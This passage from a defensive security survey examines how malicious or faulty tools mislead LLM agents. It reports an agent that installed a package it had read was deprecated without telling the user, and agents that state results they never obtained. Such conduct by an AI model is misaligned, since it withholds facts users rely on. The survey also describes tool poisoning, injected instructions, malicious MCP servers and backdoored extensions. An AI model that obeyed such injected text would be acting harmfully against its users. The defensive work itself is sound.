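Aun and colleagues call the assumption behind the usual rule invocation purity: what a call sends to each destination depends only on data that destination may see. Their formal version concerns the sequence of requests that call k sends to destination d. Slightly simplified, it requires a function F, fixed by the tool's code, such that

Req_k(d) = F(m, X_d, s_d, τ, R_d).

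Here m is public information about the call, such as the function's name, and X_d is the content of the inputs that d may see. The term s_d is stored state within d's clearance, τ is the clock and the random seed, and R_d is the set of replies from outside hosts that are also within that clearance. If two runs agree on all five arguments but send d different requests, the tool has violated the condition.

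A body can violate it by carrying state across calls, as `read_invoice` did with the payslip, or by mixing items within one call. As an example of mixing, suppose an employee has paid a supplier with her own money. To arrange the refund, `lookup_account` receives the invoice, labelled "finance", and her personnel record, labelled "hr". The body legitimately queries an outside bank directory, which is cleared for finance data only, but includes her salary in the query. A list of permitted hosts doesn't prevent this, because the directory is on the list. Starting a fresh process for every call doesn't prevent it either, because both documents arrive in the same call.

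Setting the tool's clearance to the intersection of its hosts' clearances would stop the leak. The directory has no clearance for "hr", so the policy layer would block the personnel record from reaching `lookup_account`, but then the agent couldn't arrange the refund. To allow such calls, Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, which runs separate copies of a tool and gives each copy only the data that its destinations may receive.

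### Labels that accumulate, and what they cost

The repair for a reply from a tool with memory is a label that joins everything the tool may have seen. Let L_k be the label of the reply to call k. Then

L_k = L_{k−1} ∪ ℓ(a₁) ∪ … ∪ ℓ(aₙ),

and the starting value L₀ contains the tags of every file the process can read. In the example this gives the second reply the label {hr}, and the policy layer refuses the mail to the newspaper.

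When several employees use a remote tool, the deployer may be unable to track all its earlier inputs. Aun and colleagues then assume the worst and label every reply with the tool's whole clearance c(f). This is safe as long as the tool gets the company's data only through checked calls, because the policy layer never sends it anything outside c(f), so the tool can't have stored any company data outside c(f).

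The integrity guarantee for a tool labelled "untrusted" holds even if the tool stores data between calls, because that label is already the worst case. A tool labelled "trusted" can break the guarantee by storing a forged account number from an outsider's email and returning it in a later call whose arguments are all trusted.

Cumulative labels also restrict uncompromised tools. Once `read_invoice` has opened one payslip, every press release it returns has the label {hr}, so the agent cannot mail any of them to a newspaper. In a small test with an uncompromised remote tool, Aun and colleagues found that worst-case labels blocked all three attempted public posts, whereas labels from the current call blocked only one. Three posts are too few to estimate a rate, but the direction of the difference follows from the formula, because L_k can only grow.

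*Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels that a call receives from inputs that did not influence it. It reduces this by estimating which inputs influenced each call and dropping the labels of the rest. This suits calls written by a language model. In a replay of 120 agent turns, an integrity policy using the reduced labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. Applying such estimates to a compromised tool body would be a mistake, because the attacker decides what flows through it and can disguise the traces.

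A simpler way to limit this drawback is to run two instances of `read_invoice` with separate processes and storage, one for personnel files and one for everything else. The second instance never receives a payslip, so its replies don't get the "hr" tag. This works for a local tool, but the publisher of a remote tool could combine the data from both instances on its own servers.

### Authority the tool legitimately holds

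A clerk approves an email to the paper supplier with last month's invoice attached. The policy layer checks the recipient and the attachment and allows the call. The code inside `send_mail` then blind-copies the email to the attacker's address and returns "sent". A published mail tool, postmark-mcp, blind-copied its users' emails in this way.

Clearance doesn't stop a compromised mail tool from misusing a message, because the tool has to receive it. A list of allowed hosts doesn't either, because the tool has to reach the mail server. The output "sent" is true but incomplete, and labeling it doesn't protect the message. A compromised `pay` could likewise replace an account number after every check had approved it. Aun and colleagues describe a related limit of their own guarantee, which restricts the data a request carries but doesn't ensure that anyone wants the request. For example, a command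 to delete a file can do great damage without containing any secret.

Lampson's note offers a remedy in its discussion of bills. The owner of a service has to receive a bill, and a dishonest service can encode the customer's data in the amount. Lampson's masking rule lets the customer determine everything the service puts into such a channel. The customer works out the bill from the vendor's published specifications, and the service may reject the job, as a supplier may reject a purchase order. For covert channels, such as the service's effect on the system's load, Lampson added a second rule, enforcement, which requires the operating system's supervisor to make the service's behaviour conform to what the customer specified.

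For the invoice agent, this means taking the mail password away from `send_mail` and giving it to a gateway outside the tool. The tool composes the message, and the gateway sends it only if the recipients and attachments match those the policy layer approved. A payment gateway would check the account and the amount in the same way. The company still has to trust the gateway, but it is a short program that its own staff can write and read.

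The gateway can't check the meaning of free text, so a body with access to a secret could still hide it in the wording of an email to an approved recipient who works with the attacker. The deployer also can't install a gateway when the publisher's own servers send the mail, and can then only limit in advance the authority it hands over. For example, it could give a remote payment service a bank key that allows payments totalling no more than 5,000 euros a day, and only to accounts the company has confirmed.

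### A label records origin, not truth

Suppose `lookup_account` also returns the status of an invoice, and it reports an open invoice as already paid. The agent tells the clerk, and nobody pays the supplier. A policy layer can't prevent this by refusing a call, because nobody attempts a payment. False values can also reach steps where the policy deliberately allows untrusted data. For example, the company allows untrusted text in emails, so the agent can send a supplier a wrong balance without breaking any rule.

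*SPA* also treats the user's screen as a sink, with its own policy. A deployer could use that policy to keep untrusted values off the screen, but a clerk who asks for an invoice's status needs to see the answer. Showing the answer labeled "unverified" is more useful, but every answer from that tool would have the same label, whether right or wrong.

Models do not reliably notice tool errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. *RSure-Agent* (2026) studied agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. The tools reported no anomaly when they returned wrong observations, and at least 82 per cent of these errors propagated through the task. A deployer who wants to catch false results therefore has to add a check, and the available checks differ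 considerably in what they catch.

**Range checks** take the least work. A rule might reject a negative amount, a date in the wrong year or an account number with invalid check digits. These rules catch many bugs, such as a tool that returns cents instead of euros, but they miss a correct value attached to the wrong thing. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a tool that returns the highest revenue, 450,000 dollars, with the name of the wrong store. The amount is real, so no rule about amounts can detect the error. Similarly, the attacker's account number in the invoice agent is valid but attached to the wrong supplier. An attacker who knows the permitted range can also stay inside it.

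*RSure-Agent* combines fixed rules with an estimate of how reliable each tool is for the task, and requires tools to return evidence of how they reached a result. This is a sensible defence against faults, but it is much weaker against a compromised tool, because whoever controls the tool writes both the result and the evidence.

**Checkable answers** give stronger protection where they exist. Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as the solution to an equation, which anyone can substitute back in. The agent can check an invoice total by adding up the lines, provided the addition runs outside the suspect tool. It can't check an account number this way, because the digits don't prove who owns the account. The company could make account numbers checkable by asking suppliers to sign a dated statement of their account, which it would verify with a cryptographic key it already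 has. A compromised `lookup_account` could then withhold the statement or return an old one, but could not forge a new one.

Checking each item doesn't reveal what is missing. If a tool returns three of the four overdue invoices, all three pass. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found similar omissions in a research system used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The tools worked correctly, but the text they printed left out search limits and caps on the number of results. In one test, models acting as verifiers accepted a wrong answer in all 90 trials when they read this text, and rejected it in all 90 when the text included the missing facts.

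A second independent source is the best remedy for facts that nobody can compute, such as who owns an account. Suppose `lookup_account` is wrong by accident for one invoice in 500, and the company's contract file is wrong for one in 200. If the errors are independent, both are wrong for one invoice in 100,000, and comparing them misses an error only when both give the same wrong account. If both sources read the same database, comparing them won't reveal that database's errors.

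Tao and Yin's experiments show that an agent's ability to correct a false answer depends heavily on whether its source is still corrupted. In one experiment, agents that had received corrupted results for 24 questions about public data tables got a second attempt, with two runs per question. With clean evidence, agents that started afresh answered correctly in all 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work did so in 47. When the evidence was still corrupted, neither group answered any question correctly. In a set of 1,572 runs, many with repeated corruption, Tao and Yin counted 101 cases in which an agent checked and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

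Calling the same tool again helps only if the fault is temporary. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a test of mathematical agents, counts repeating a computation as a check, along with using a different method or a formal verifier. But it corrupts at most one tool call per trial, so repeating a corrupted call gives an uncorrupted result. The test also measures how often agents reject valid output. In an agent that handles payments, such a false alarm would delay a legitimate payment.

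Two sources can also contain the same error even if they are stored in separate databases. If a fraudster takes over the supplier's mailbox and announces a new account, a careless clerk may enter it in both the register and the contract file. When the sources disagree, someone has to call the supplier to find out which one is wrong. A new supplier may have no second source to check against. The company's remaining protection is then the one Lampson mentioned, a stored copy of the wrong output to support a claim, which becomes useful only when the supplier asks about the missing payment.

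## Compromised tools found in use

In most known cases, compromised agent software leaked data or took over the user's machine. Security companies found these cases by examining packages for suspicious code. None of the cases below was discovered because a tool gave a wrong answer.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. In September 2025, a developer using the account name phanpak offered a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package let an agent send email through a Postmark account. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the developer copied the code from Postmark's own MCP server on GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark later said it had not published its server on npm before the incident, so anyone searching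 there would have found only the copy.

The first 15 versions of the tool sent mail correctly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing message to an address at giftshop.club, which the intended recipients could not see. The developer therefore received a copy of every password reset, invoice and internal memo the tool sent.

The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the new line told agents to add the blind copy. Koi's account places the line in the tool's own code, where the model had no way to detect the extra field. This difference determines which defences could have worked. A policy layer could have refused the call if the agent had written the address into it, but the tool's code added the address later, so the call contained only the recipient the user wanted.

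The tool leaked its arguments, so neither labels on its output nor a clearance check would have limited the leak. A mail gateway outside the tool would have stopped the first copy.

This leak left a trace outside the tool, although Lampson expected a leak to leave no sign. Koi and Postmark both told users to search their email logs, where the blind copies could appear. A company that regularly compared those logs with the messages its agent had proposed could have found the extra address without reading any code.

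When Koi's researchers contacted the developer, he gave no explanation and deleted the package. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines continued to work. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry published on 26 September in a public database of malicious packages, lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards.

### How long it was trusted and how many used it

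Release dates suggest that the Postmark-MCP package was legitimate for only two days before it became malicious. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. Koi, by contrast, describes a package that had become part of developers' daily work, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious.

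*postmark-mcp*, ReversingLabs' record of the package, makes the short history more plausible. It shows that version 1.0.18 appeared about nine days before the security company reported it as malware. If the company did so at about the time of OSV's entry, version 1.0.18 also dates from around 17 September. A developer who moved from 1.0.16 to 1.0.18 that quickly could have published the earlier versions in two days.

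The download figures support the same conclusion. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while Paubox, an email company, reports a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm. At 1,500 a week, the package would reach that total in about eight days, so both figures can be right if it existed for little more than a week, but not if it was downloaded at that rate for months.

Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is a guess that assumes 20 per cent of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation. At 10 to 50 emails a day per organisation, this gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the 300 but bases it on 15,000 users. Twenty per cent of 15,000 is 3,000, so the 15,000 probably has an extra zero.

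Downloads are also a poor measure of victims. One company may download a package many times, and automated systems that copy or scan the registry add to the total. Koi does not name any affected organisation. It also has a reason to prefer a high estimate, because it sells a product that blocks suspicious packages. The backdoor is well established, because Postmark, OSV and ReversingLabs all identify the package as malicious, but the number of organisations that had email stolen through it is unknown.

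### The tampered Claude Code extension

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Cursor is a code editor with its own extension marketplace. On 29 October 2026 the marketplace offered a version of the Claude Code extension that someone had modified to open a backdoor into developers' machines. It was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026), a Reuters report on Cursor's disclosure. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) cites the title of Cursor's notice, which identifies two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313.

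Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) quotes Cursor's notice and Phorion, a macOS security firm that analysed the package. The attacker had added code to the start of the extension's main file, and the rest of the file looked like the normal extension. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the user had asked the agent to do anything.

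The code added the attacker's key to the machine's list of keys accepted for login over SSH, a standard protocol for remote access. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back to the machine, and retried about every 60 seconds. It also installed startup entries so that it would run again after a reboot.

The code sent the attacker the user's name, the machine's name, the email address set in Git and the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or cloud keys. It did not send the values of those variables. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, noted that the attacker could tell from the names alone which machines to target first.

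The remote login failed on most machines. It needed a running SSH service, and Cursor said that the extension lacked the administrator rights to start one on most Mac and Windows computers. On Macs, the attacker's script also had a bug. It checked whether remote login was off, got an error because it lacked administrator rights, and skipped the step that turned the service on. Macs that already allowed remote login were still open to the attacker.

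Cursor's figure of 5,000 is therefore an upper limit on affected users, and gives little indication of how many machines the attacker could enter. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports about 5,000 infected users, which is a stronger claim than Cursor made. The article also notes that Cursor has not explained how the attacker got the files into its marketplace.

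Early reports also placed the extension on Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors use. menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor* reports that Phorion corrected this on 31 October and named Cursor's marketplace instead. Microsoft published its analysis of the code on 30 October. Mynavi News reports that Microsoft found the same key, tunnel and startup mechanisms, and that Anthropic told Microsoft its own systems were not compromised.

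This incident doesn't fit any of the three failures, because the attacker changed the program that runs the agent instead of a tool the agent calls. The damage came through the process's privileges, and labels on tool output could not have limited it. The attacker could also have removed any labeling or policy check that ran inside the extension.

Confinement would have been the better defence, because an extension that could not write to the SSH key file or contact unknown hosts could not have planted the key or sent out the data. The missing administrator rights happened to have a similar effect.

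Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Help Net Security that checking the publisher's name is useless when the listing is genuine, and that monitoring should catch an extension that plants SSH keys within seconds. His argument for monitoring is convincing in the Cursor case, since a coding extension has no reason to plant such a key. Postmark-mcp would have been harder to catch this way, because it was a mail tool sending mail through the usual mail service.

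Deployers can also wait before they install an update. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a short review window for new releases, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. A one-day delay would have avoided the two Cursor versions, which were available for about 11 hours. It would not have helped against postmark-mcp, because OSV's entry came nine days after the malicious release.

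### Copied agents, gateways and skills

A year before the Cursor incident, an attacker put a modified copy of Claude Code on npm. MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) reports that the package contained the real program and three extra files. The program behaved normally while the extra files intercepted its traffic to Anthropic and sent the user's prompts, conversations and login data to the attacker. The package first appeared in August 2025 and had gone through 19 versions by the time Safety, a supply-chain security company, identified it on 27 October. It had 435 downloads when npm removed it.

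This was also a leak, but it exposed the whole conversation, which a compromised tool does not normally receive. Labels on tool output would not have limited it, because the extra files copied the traffic between the program and the model, which an agent needs in order to work.

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that passes requests from applications to language models. TechCentral's *Hackers are hiding malware behind AI agents that antivirus cannot see* reports that the altered version collected credentials, login tokens, cloud keys and cryptocurrency keys. According to Thoughtworks, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that someone used stolen credentials within hours of each of the group's intrusions into developer tools. The theft did not depend on any tool's output, so labels would not have helped here either. Short-lived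 credentials would have reduced the loss if they had expired before the attackers could use them.

Labels are more useful against an attack that Sergey Lozhkin of the security company Kaspersky described to TechCentral and others at a company event. The attack uses agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The skill looks legitimate when the user installs it, but it directs the agent to an outside server for further instructions. Those instructions reach the agent as text. If the runtime labels that text "untrusted", a policy layer can block a payment or an email that results from it. A review of the skill at installation would find only a web address, and the attacker can change what that address returns at any time.

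### Old servers that nobody will repair

Some tools are dangerous because their developers have stopped fixing their faults. Anthropic published several MCP servers as reference examples and later archived some. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that Glow Labs, part of a security company, examined transcripts of real coding sessions. When a developer asked for a connection to GitHub, for instance, the agent installed an archived reference server even though GitHub maintains its own server.

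Glow studied only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98 per cent of them, the agent appears to have taken the server's package name from its model's training data. In the other 2 per cent, the user had asked for the package by name. These percentages do not measure how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers. In one session, the agent looked the package up, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

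The deprecated packages that Glow counted had more than 17.3 million npm downloads from July 2025 onwards. Like the postmark-mcp figure, this one is limited because it counts downloads rather than users, but it does show that the archived servers were still widely used. One of them, server-github, had 185,239 downloads in a single week.

An archived server may still do exactly what its description says, so age alone does not make it compromised. But Glow found four high-severity flaws in the reference servers, and the worst of them makes a tool depart from its declared behaviour. The Puppeteer server is meant to let an agent control a web browser, but an attacker who gets the agent to read a malicious instruction can make it use the server to start any program on the machine. The developer has approved web browsing, and the software around the agent treats the new program as covered by that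 approval.

The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaw.

Labels could limit an attack of this kind, because the attacker's text has to pass through the agent before it reaches the faulty tool. But a deployer normally lets a browser tool run after the agent has read untrusted pages, because the tool is meant for reading them. So the policy would also have to require a trusted value for whichever input can start a program, and a deployer who believes the tool only controls a browser has no reason to add that requirement. Confining the server's process would work even if the deployer didn't know about the flaw.

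The remedies are also harder to apply than for malicious packages. Nadav Cohen, a researcher at Glow, found no case in which npm had removed a package because of a vulnerability. Owners can withdraw a package themselves only if it has one owner, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no other public package depends on it. Delaying updates doesn't help with a server that will get no more of them. A deployer can instead refuse deprecated packages and switch to the server that the service's owner maintains.

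### Counts of suspicious tools

Individual incidents cannot show how common compromised tools are. OX Security, another company that sells protection for software supply chains, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they came from npm, from PyPI (the main public registry for Python code), and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. The main figures are:

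| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Code that runs during installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Flagged agent skills |
| Code that runs during installation or import | 0% | Flagged agent skills |
| Instructions to send data out | 44% | Agent skills, probably the flagged ones |
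| Source owner found | 70% | MCP servers, flagged or all |
| Runs on the publisher's infrastructure | 67% | MCP servers, flagged or all |
| Malicious in the first version observed | 82% | MCP servers, presumably flagged ones |

Tool poisoning here means a poisoned tool description. The 22 per cent is a share of the MCP servers that OX had already flagged, not of all MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many servers OX flagged, so readers can't work out what proportion of the 542,207 components were suspicious. The scanner may also have flagged some servers wrongly.

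OX concludes that instructions aimed at the agent have become more common than malicious code in some of these collections. If so, labels would help against much of the problem, because the agent still has to propose the harmful call. For this to work, the system would also have to treat skill files and tool descriptions as untrusted. ARM does this for tool descriptions, but FIDES does not.

The comparison between instructions and code is not clear-cut, though. About two thirds of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's infrastructure, so they ran nothing on the user's machine during installation. OX could read their descriptions but not verify their code. The 16 per cent also excludes malicious code that runs only when an agent calls the tool. The line in postmark-mcp ran when the agent sent an email, so it would not have counted in either category.

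The 82 per cent figure counts servers that were already malicious in the first version OX observed. If they had no earlier clean version, comparing a new version with an old one could not have exposed the attack, and postmark-mcp, whose early versions were clean, would be an exception. But OX only began its study in July 2026, so a server that turned malicious in June would also count as malicious from the start.

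OX could identify a source owner for 93 per cent of npm packages but only 70 per cent of MCP servers. If a deployer suffers a loss from one of the other 30 per cent, they may not know whom to ask for the code or for compensation. Knowing the owner does not guarantee that a server is safe, since the developer of postmark-mcp used his real name.

Other security companies have counted different things, so adding their figures to OX's would be meaningless. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that Check Point found security problems in 40 per cent of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined. These are weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, not tools that have already done harm. Kaspersky, according to TechCentral, detected more than 15,000 malware samples disguised as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini programs in the first five months of 2026. The samples are distinct files,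 but many may be variants of one another, and they imitate whole applications instead of single tools.

ETN also describes a flaw, since repaired, that Check Point found in Claude Code. A configuration file inside a software project could start a malicious MCP server without warning the developer. Anyone able to add a file to the project could therefore give the agent a tool that would not have been on a company's approved list.

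### Why false results are missing from the record

In none of these incidents did an agent rely on a wrong fact returned by a tool. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the methods that uncovered the incidents are poorly suited to finding them. ReversingLabs classified postmark-mcp partly because its files matched the typical behaviour of programs that steal information. Phorion's evidence included a planted key and a connection to a stranger's server. A `lookup_account` tool needs neither to return an attacker's account number. Someone only has to alter one entry in its table, and a scanner cannot determine which account belongs to the supplier.

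The 67 per cent of MCP servers that run on their publishers' machines are even harder to check, because the deployer cannot inspect the table or the code, and nothing unusual happens on the deployer's network.

Even a victim who notices the error may not trace it to the tool. A company that has paid the wrong account might report ordinary invoice fraud, blame the clerk who approved the payment, or assume that the language model invented the number. To identify the tool as the source, the company would need a stored copy of the tool's output and a correct value to compare it with. This is harder when an agent summarises the output and nobody keeps the original.

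Accidental faults are even less likely to enter security records. OSV lists postmark-mcp because the package stole email. If a bug makes a lookup tool return the wrong account for one invoice in 500, the developer may correct it in a routine update and describe it as a fix for a matching error. Users who installed the update would have little reason to recheck earlier payments.

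## Experiments in which a malicious or faulty tool misleads an agent

The incident record contains no cases of false results, but researchers can produce them in experiments. They write the wrong output, so they know the correct answer and can see which one the agent used. They also choose the tools, tasks and attacks, so a success rate applies to those conditions and doesn't measure how often deployers encounter the problem.

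### Tools that insert themselves beside other tools

Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, studied malicious tools that get an agent to call them just before or just after an honest tool, so an attacker doesn't have to compromise the honest tool itself. The malicious tool offers a small service that the honest one seems to need. For example, one honest tool searched for financial news and required a company's stock-market symbol. When the researchers added a tool that converted company names into symbols, the agent called it first, even though the model already knew the symbols.

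In the invoice agent, a malicious tool might be described as a format check for account numbers, to be run before each payment. Even if `lookup_account` and `pay` were both uncompromised, the account number would pass through the attacker's code between the two calls.

Once an agent calls a malicious tool, the tool can collect data that other tools have produced, or corrupt what they receive or return. In one demonstration, a tool that prepared video searches replaced a query about a political candidate with one about a scandal. In another, a tool described as validating financial data raised the share prices in that data by 10 per cent. A third tool was described as checking a location the user had typed, and the agent also gave it the user's physical location.

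Harvesting requires the agent to pass the data as an argument, so a clearance check could block the call. Labels on output help less against the altered video search, because a search tool normally accepts untrusted text.

Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used frameworks for building agents. They ran 66, leaving out tools that needed a paid account or an elaborate set-up. Their test program, Chord, used GPT-4o to write a malicious companion for each tool and then tried the companion on suitable tasks. The test measured whether the malicious companions could exploit the 66 original tools, which were benign.

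| Framework | Tools run | Agent called the malicious tool | Malicious tool harvested data | Malicious tool corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama-Index | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 66 | 50 | 48 | 45 |

A tool counted as susceptible if the attack worked in at least one of five attempts, so the totals are a poor guide to how often an attack works. To measure this better, Li and colleagues ran a smaller test, repeating the attacks on ten susceptible tools with no defence in place. When the malicious tool was designed to run before the legitimate one, the agent called it in 78 per cent of attempts, but the corruption succeeded in only 18 per cent. When it was designed to run afterwards, the figures were 73 and 41 per cent. Corrupting data is therefore much less reliable than getting called, although an attacker whose tool runs thousands of times may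 not need a high success rate.

The malicious tool was already among the agent's tools in every test, and Chord generated tasks that called for the honest one. The results show how much influence a tool's description has after installation, but not how likely a deployer is to install the malicious tool. In a separate trial with the model Qwen2.5, the agent could choose between Google Search and a malicious search tool whose description promised fast answers. It chose the malicious tool for all 30 queries.

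### Malicious servers on different hosts

In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whole servers. Besides tools, an MCP server can offer resources, which are data for the user or the model to load, and prompts, which are reusable templates. The researchers treated the description, code and output of each of these three types as a separate place for an attack, which gives nine categories. The server's own description, configuration and start-up code bring the total to twelve.

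They built one malicious server for each category and tested most of them on three hosts: Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple host based on the open-source framework fast-agent. They used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in ten combinations of host and model. They ran each attack 15 times per combination, each time in a new conversation.

The server with a malicious tool body succeeded in all 150 runs. This confirms that the attack works but provides almost no information about the models, because the code runs as soon as the agent calls the tool and none of the hosts compared the tool's behaviour with its description.

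The server with malicious tool output also succeeded in all 150 runs, with every model passing the harmful content on to the user. This result is more informative because the models could have objected to what they read. But it comes from one server, so it doesn't establish the success rate for the rest of the category, which includes false information, phishing links and instructions to call other tools.

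Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89 per cent of runs on average, and the exceptions depended on the host. With GPT-4o, the attack always worked on fast-agent and never worked on Cursor. When Zhao and colleagues gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions that the host adds to every conversation), the success rate fell from 100 per cent to 6.7 per cent, or one run in 15. The same prompt did little to protect other models on Cursor, where the attack worked in at least 93 per cent of runs. A deployer therefore can't judge the risk from the model or the host alone.

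The way a host presents data also mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4, misleading text in a resource succeeded in every run on Claude Desktop but in only 13 per cent of runs on fast-agent. Claude Desktop passes the resource to the model as a text file, while fast-agent inserts it directly into the user's message. Changing the host or model helps a deployer only against attacks that have to persuade the model, and it made no difference to the attack that used a compromised tool body.

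### Two scanners and 120 malicious servers

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether existing scanners detect such servers. They wrote a generator that combines malicious and harmless components, used it to produce ten servers for each of the twelve categories, and ran two open-source scanners on all 120.

The first, mcp-scan, flagged four servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It mainly checks descriptions and the flow of information between tools, and largely ignores the other components. It also has to start a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan is complete.

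The second scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read the configuration and source code. It did much better on harmful launch commands and injected code, but it often missed misleading text, including in tool output. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents, and the results were unstable.

All 120 servers were malicious, so the test could not measure false alarms. A scanner that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The generator also drew on only ten malicious tools, so the servers were much less varied than one might expect from a set of 120.

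Weibo Zhao, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* that he knows of no tool that covers all twelve categories. He recommends checking whether the code matches its description. That check could have exposed the extra line in postmark-mcp, but not an altered entry in a supplier table.

### Instructions inside a tool's response

The servers in that study mixed many kinds of harm. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated misleading output and compared three attacker aims: extracting the user's data, replacing the task and altering the final answer. It used 200 test cases built from ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that call online services. Each case cut off a recorded run partway and placed an attack in the latest tool response. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for seven of the nine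 models tested.

| Model | Extract data | Replace the task | Alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 26.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 77.8 | 16.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98.8 | 37.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 89.7 | 31.5 | 16.2 |
| InternLM2.5, 7 billion | 85.2 | 51.2 | 7.2 |
| InternLM2.5, 20 billion | 82.3 | 26.7 | 9.5 |

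Of the three attacks, extracting data worked best. GPT-4o completed 75.5 per cent of the tasks without the attack and 73.1 per cent with it, so a user who judged the agent by its results would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Replacing the task was much easier to notice, because GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 78.2 to 49.4 per cent. All three attacks depend on what the agent does after reading the tool's response, so a policy layer has a chance to refuse a harmful call.

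In all three families, the larger model resisted the first two attacks better but was more likely to alter its answer under the third. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the third attack resembles an ordinary user request, and that larger models are better at following such requests. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three pairs of models.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and all ran in the same simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The rates are good evidence that text in a tool's response can redirect an agent, but they are a poor estimate of how often this would happen with a current agent.

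### Noticing a wrong value

A false result contains no suspicious instruction. To avoid being misled, the agent has to recognise that the value itself is wrong.

An early test in *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator and 300 arithmetic problems at three levels of difficulty. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. According to Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), models often accepted the wrong number, although a short warning in the prompt helped them detect errors. The models only had to judge one output when asked.

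Kraishan's own experiment tested agents in the middle of longer tasks. Six models, a reasoning and an ordinary version of each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel service and a share-trading account. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call either reported an error, such as a timeout, or returned a plausible but wrong value: a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent, a list with an item missing or a field with different contents.

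In this experiment, agents flagged 91 per cent of explicit errors but only 59 per cent of plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where the tool had worked correctly. If they would have reported a problem at that rate anyway, the wrong values caused a report in only about 44 per cent of the trials that would otherwise have passed without comment. For explicit errors, the figure is 88 per cent.

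Wrong values had little measurable effect on what the agents did. When a tool returned a wrong value, the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run in 60.4 per cent of trials. Two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3 per cent, so the difference is within normal variation. These results do not show that the invoice company would be safe. Kraishan points out that the measure misses a wrong value that the agent only reports to the user. The fault also occurred only once per trial, and later calls worked normally, whereas a compromised `lookup_account` could return the attacker's account every time, and the agent would use that account in a payment.

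*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that in 6 to 26 per cent of runs with a faulty tool, the agent confidently stated a result it had never obtained. The rate was 38 per cent when the tool returned only part of the data, whereas agents usually admitted failure when the tool refused the request. Agents fabricated results when they accepted the faulty data on first seeing it, before retrying anything. A malicious tool could therefore do more damage by returning three of four overdue invoices than by returning none.

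An agent can also rely on a tool's approval instead of its own judgement. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which a tool had approved a spatially impossible result and none of eleven models objected. The models were also weak at spatial reasoning, so they may not have noticed that the result was impossible. This single case was chosen to illustrate a type of failure and does not show how common it is.

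### Using a wrong value despite knowing better

An agent that repeats a false result may simply have had no way of knowing the truth. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, separated this from misplaced trust with two measures:

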